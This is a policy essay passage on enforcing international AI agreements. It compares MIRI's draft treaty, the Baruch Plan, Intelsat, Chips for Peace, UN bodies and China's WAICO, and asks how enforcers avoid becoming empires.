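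George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep many treaties because the treaties require so little. They measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States have more to gain by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need stronger penalties. For example, every state would comply with a ban on training runs a thousand times larger than anyone could afford, but none would have to change its behavior.

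The formula for repeated play gives the same result. If cheating yields 3.1, barely more than restraint, an agreement with a discount factor of 0.9 can survive 28 periods of undetected cheating. The incident channel and the dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 are close to this kind of shallow agreement, in which cheating gains little. If both governments use them faithfully, that will be useful and officials may learn how to deal with each other, but it will be little evidence of whether either government would obey a limit on training that made it lose the lead.

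Chayes and Chayes may still be right about many smaller countries. A government with no AI experts could fail to report an incident because nobody there noticed it, and a fine would not help the government notice the next one.

### The enforcement terms of a draft treaty

A group at MIRI has written out what a deep agreement might require. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs above 10²² would need approval, and any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

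An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could order an inspection, and the host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

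The council could also recommend "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, these are meant as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and visa bans. A country with credible evidence could act without waiting for the council's permission, although the council would review the action. The attacker would have to publish its targets and its conditions for stopping, and could not use the action to seize territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

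These terms address the lack of a later round for punishment by aiming to stop a dangerous project before it finishes. They could work well against a small country that both council members wanted to stop, but they are much weaker between the two members. If Washington suspected a secret data centre in China, Beijing could veto both the inspection and any finding of a violation. The United States could still act on its own intelligence, but the two countries would then be back to threatening to sabotage each other, with a treaty to justify it. A nuclear power might also break its promise to stay calm if one of its data centres were bombed.

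Under the withdrawal clause, a country could leave on 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or make them unusable. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice and has no such condition. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed didn't make it give up its weapons. The condition on chips would prevent a country that complied from leaving in order to race. But a government that had already decided to race would probably keep its chips, and the others would again have to choose between using force and giving way.

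MIRI's group accepts that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. It suggests starting with declarations, notifications and joint work on verification. Those early steps would be what Downs and his co-authors call shallow, so their success would not prove that the final treaty could hold.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

A state is also more likely to stay in an agreement if it benefits from the terms and has a say in them. The United States tried to write such terms for nuclear weapons in June 1946, when no other country had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, its representative, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every uranium mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb. Violators would face swift punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. The United States would give up its bombs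 only after the system was working.

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and insisted on keeping the veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

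Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused any plan, but the terms gave him little reason to accept. He would have had to open his country to inspectors and stop his project while the Americans kept their weapons. Most UN members were friendlier to Washington than to Moscow, so without a veto he could expect to lose important votes.

An AI agreement would face both problems. If China had to declare its data centres and stop training while American companies kept models it could not match, it would be accepting second place in exchange for a promise. The two countries could instead move in small steps at the same time, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped. Voting is harder to fix. Baruch's plan would have given the great powers no veto over punishment, and the Soviet Union refused it. MIRI's draft gives both rivals a veto, which makes the agreement easier for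 them to accept but leaves the council unable to punish either.

### How Intelsat shared control

The United States had more success with communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up in 1964 to own and run a global satellite system. The United States had the money and technology to build one alone, but it wanted partners because it hoped to win support in developing countries during the Cold War and needed other countries to build or host ground stations.

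Intelsat gave each member votes in proportion to its expected use of the system, which initially gave the United States 60.1%. The agreement guaranteed that the US share would never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without US support. But on 14 important subjects the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes, which it could not get without some European support. For some of these subjects, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could only delay decisions on those subjects.

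Members also received a return on the money they invested and free access to the technology. The European governments had considered building a rival system but found they couldn't. They accepted American control partly because the 1964 agreement was temporary and Washington had promised to negotiate a new one. Washington kept its promise, and from 1973 the new agreement limited the United States to 40% of the votes. The American company that managed the system also began to hand over control.

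Intelsat, the international communications satellite network, reached every continent by 1969. Intelsat shows that a leading country can share control of a valuable technology and still get what it wants. It is weaker evidence that rivals would share control, since the Soviet Union stayed out and launched its own system in 1971.

The timing may also be hard to repeat. In 1964 everybody expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could count on a stronger position at the next negotiation. With artificial general intelligence, the lead might grow instead, and the leading country could then refuse to renegotiate. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments once one member had a decisive advantage.

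Giving countries votes in proportion to their use of AI would also be unpopular with those that use little of it. According to *lit review of some international organisations*, developing countries pushed back against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s. American negotiators had left these countries out of the first Intelsat talks, partly because the Americans expected them to demand one vote per country.

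### Benefits that a member can lose

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes using both benefits and penalties to keep states inside the rules. The United States and its democratic allies would offer membership to most countries willing to follow common safety rules. Members that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members, and all members would keep outsiders from getting dangerous systems or the chips to build them. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

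The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe recognises that many poorer countries think the nuclear version delivered too little, and wants them to help design the benefits from the start. They could choose from cheap access to models, computing power reserved for their use, help adapting models to local needs, training, or cash.

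A benefit can also weaken the agreement if the recipient can keep it after leaving. A government given 50,000 chips under the agreement could use them to equip itself for a race and then leave. If the chips were instead in another member's data centre, it would lose access to them when it left. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that strengthen a member only while it stays in the agreement.

This makes sense for enforcement, but it exposes the recipient to a sudden cut-off like the one that hit Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. A poor country would take a serious risk by relying on a service for its hospitals that a foreign government could switch off during an unrelated dispute, such as one over fishing rights. The arrangement would be safer if several members had to approve an expulsion, the treaty listed the offences that justified one, and ordinary services such as medical AI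 continued during an appeal.

### What New York and Shanghai offer

The UN and China have created bodies that weaker states can already join or take part in. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. Neither UN body deals with military AI.

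China's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). When Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, he warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports.

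WAICO is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although the UN secretary-general attended the ceremony. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that eight more countries soon joined, but that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance in August. WAICO is therefore more than a proposal, but its membership is better evidence of its diplomatic appeal than of what it can do.

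| Body | What it offers weaker states | What a rule-breaker could lose |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Expert assessments that few could afford alone | Nothing, as the reports are public |
| UN Global Dialogue | A place in the discussion for every government | Nothing beyond its reputation |
| WAICO | Membership, training, research partnerships and shared open models | Training and partnerships, if members agree to withhold them |

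The UN bodies have the widest membership but offer few practical benefits. WAICO has more to offer. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions 5,000 training places for developing countries. Spread over 100 countries, that would be 50 people each, enough to staff a small regulator but not to change an economy. China's open models would matter more, but anyone can already download them, so they give states little reason to join WAICO or to fear expulsion.

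Many governments may join to have a say. Brazil and Indonesia both signed the WAICO agreement, and four months later both were on the list of countries that need American licences for advanced chips. There is no evidence that the United States was responding to their membership. Still, a government that has no vote on such a list has good reason to want a seat in another body.

None of these bodies could hold the United States or China to a limit on training. The panel could help indirectly, because a finding from scientists of many nationalities is harder to dismiss as American or Chinese propaganda. EconoTimes notes that Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at the Shanghai conference in July. WAICO could eventually set standards for its members, but if these differ from those of the United States and its allies, they could divide the blocs further.

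### When an enforcer becomes an empire

Any country strong enough to enforce a rule on AI could use the same strength for other purposes, and so gradually turn into an empire. A country that bans chip sales to states that hide dangerous training runs is enforcing a common rule, but it would be acting as an empire if it used the same officials and paperwork to ban sales to states that voted against its wishes at the UN.

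MIRI's draft treaty would give the United States and China a great deal of this power. A German company would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors to train a model just above the lower limit of 10²² operations, which takes about a week on 16 H100 chips. The American and Chinese governments could also amend the treaty by themselves, while the other members could only make recommendations. The two governments might use these powers fairly, and they could invite others onto the council, but Germany would be relying on their goodwill, a condition Pettit calls unfree.

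Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes an international project with a monopoly on artificial general intelligence, and limits that would make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. To make the plan acceptable to the US government, Forethought would let the United States run the project from day to day and give other countries real influence over only a few decisions. Whether this arrangement amounted to leadership or empire would depend on which decisions those were. A vote on who may use the finished system, and for what, would protect the other members much more than a vote on budgets.

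The political scientist John Ikenberry explains in *After Victory* (2001) why a leading state might accept limits. A country that has just won a great war can dominate the others, but they will resist, and its power will not last forever. If it ties itself to rules and gives weaker states a voice, they have less reason to unite against it, and the order it built may survive its decline. After 1945, for example, the United States joined alliances and trade bodies in which its partners could argue with it and sometimes win.

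Those ties have not always held. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval, and since 2019 it has kept the World Trade Organization's appeals body from working by refusing to accept new judges. Ikenberry's argument also depends on what the leader expects. A country that thinks its lead will fade, as the United States did with satellites, gains by establishing good rules early, but one that expects AI to make its lead permanent has less reason to bargain. Once it had a decisive advantage, only its own institutions could hold it to the rules.

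Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, puts less trust in the leader. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues that people need protection both from anarchy and from a ruler strong enough to end it. He proposes an order in which all members restrain one another. His main example is the early United States, where the states shared a government but kept their own militias, and the central army was small.

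A useful way to tell an enforcer from an empire is to ask what would happen if the strongest member cheated.

| Arrangement | Who decides on a penalty | Whether others could use it against the strongest member |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The Security Council, without a veto | Yes on paper |
| Intelsat, 1964 | The United States with some allied votes | No, since nothing passed without the United States |
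| Trade certification | The certifying body and national governments | Yes, if enough large markets took part |
| Chips for Peace | The members, under rules still to be written | Possibly, if allies withheld machines and parts |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China together | Only by acting without the council |

The chip industry could help states restrain one another. O'Keefe points out that the United States and its allies contribute over 90% of the value of the supply chain, and that no single country controls all of it. If the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments had to agree before anyone lost access to chips, Washington could not cut off a country alone, and they could threaten to cut off the United States. O'Keefe suggests formal procedures to check the more powerful members. For now, American policy is moving the other way, since the November 2026 rule on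 rented chips gives Malaysia, Taiwan and the Netherlands no vote.

These allies could not restrain China, which they would be helping to contain. For the two rivals, MIRI's group mentions a more direct method, in which American and Chinese officials would put switches in each other's data centres. If one country left the agreement, the other could permanently shut down its large chip clusters. This is close to Deudney's idea, because both sides would give up the power to race alone and neither would rule the other. The switches could also stop a cheating country before it won. But a government planning an attack could use its switch first, so each country would need armed forces and essential services that could work without those chips.
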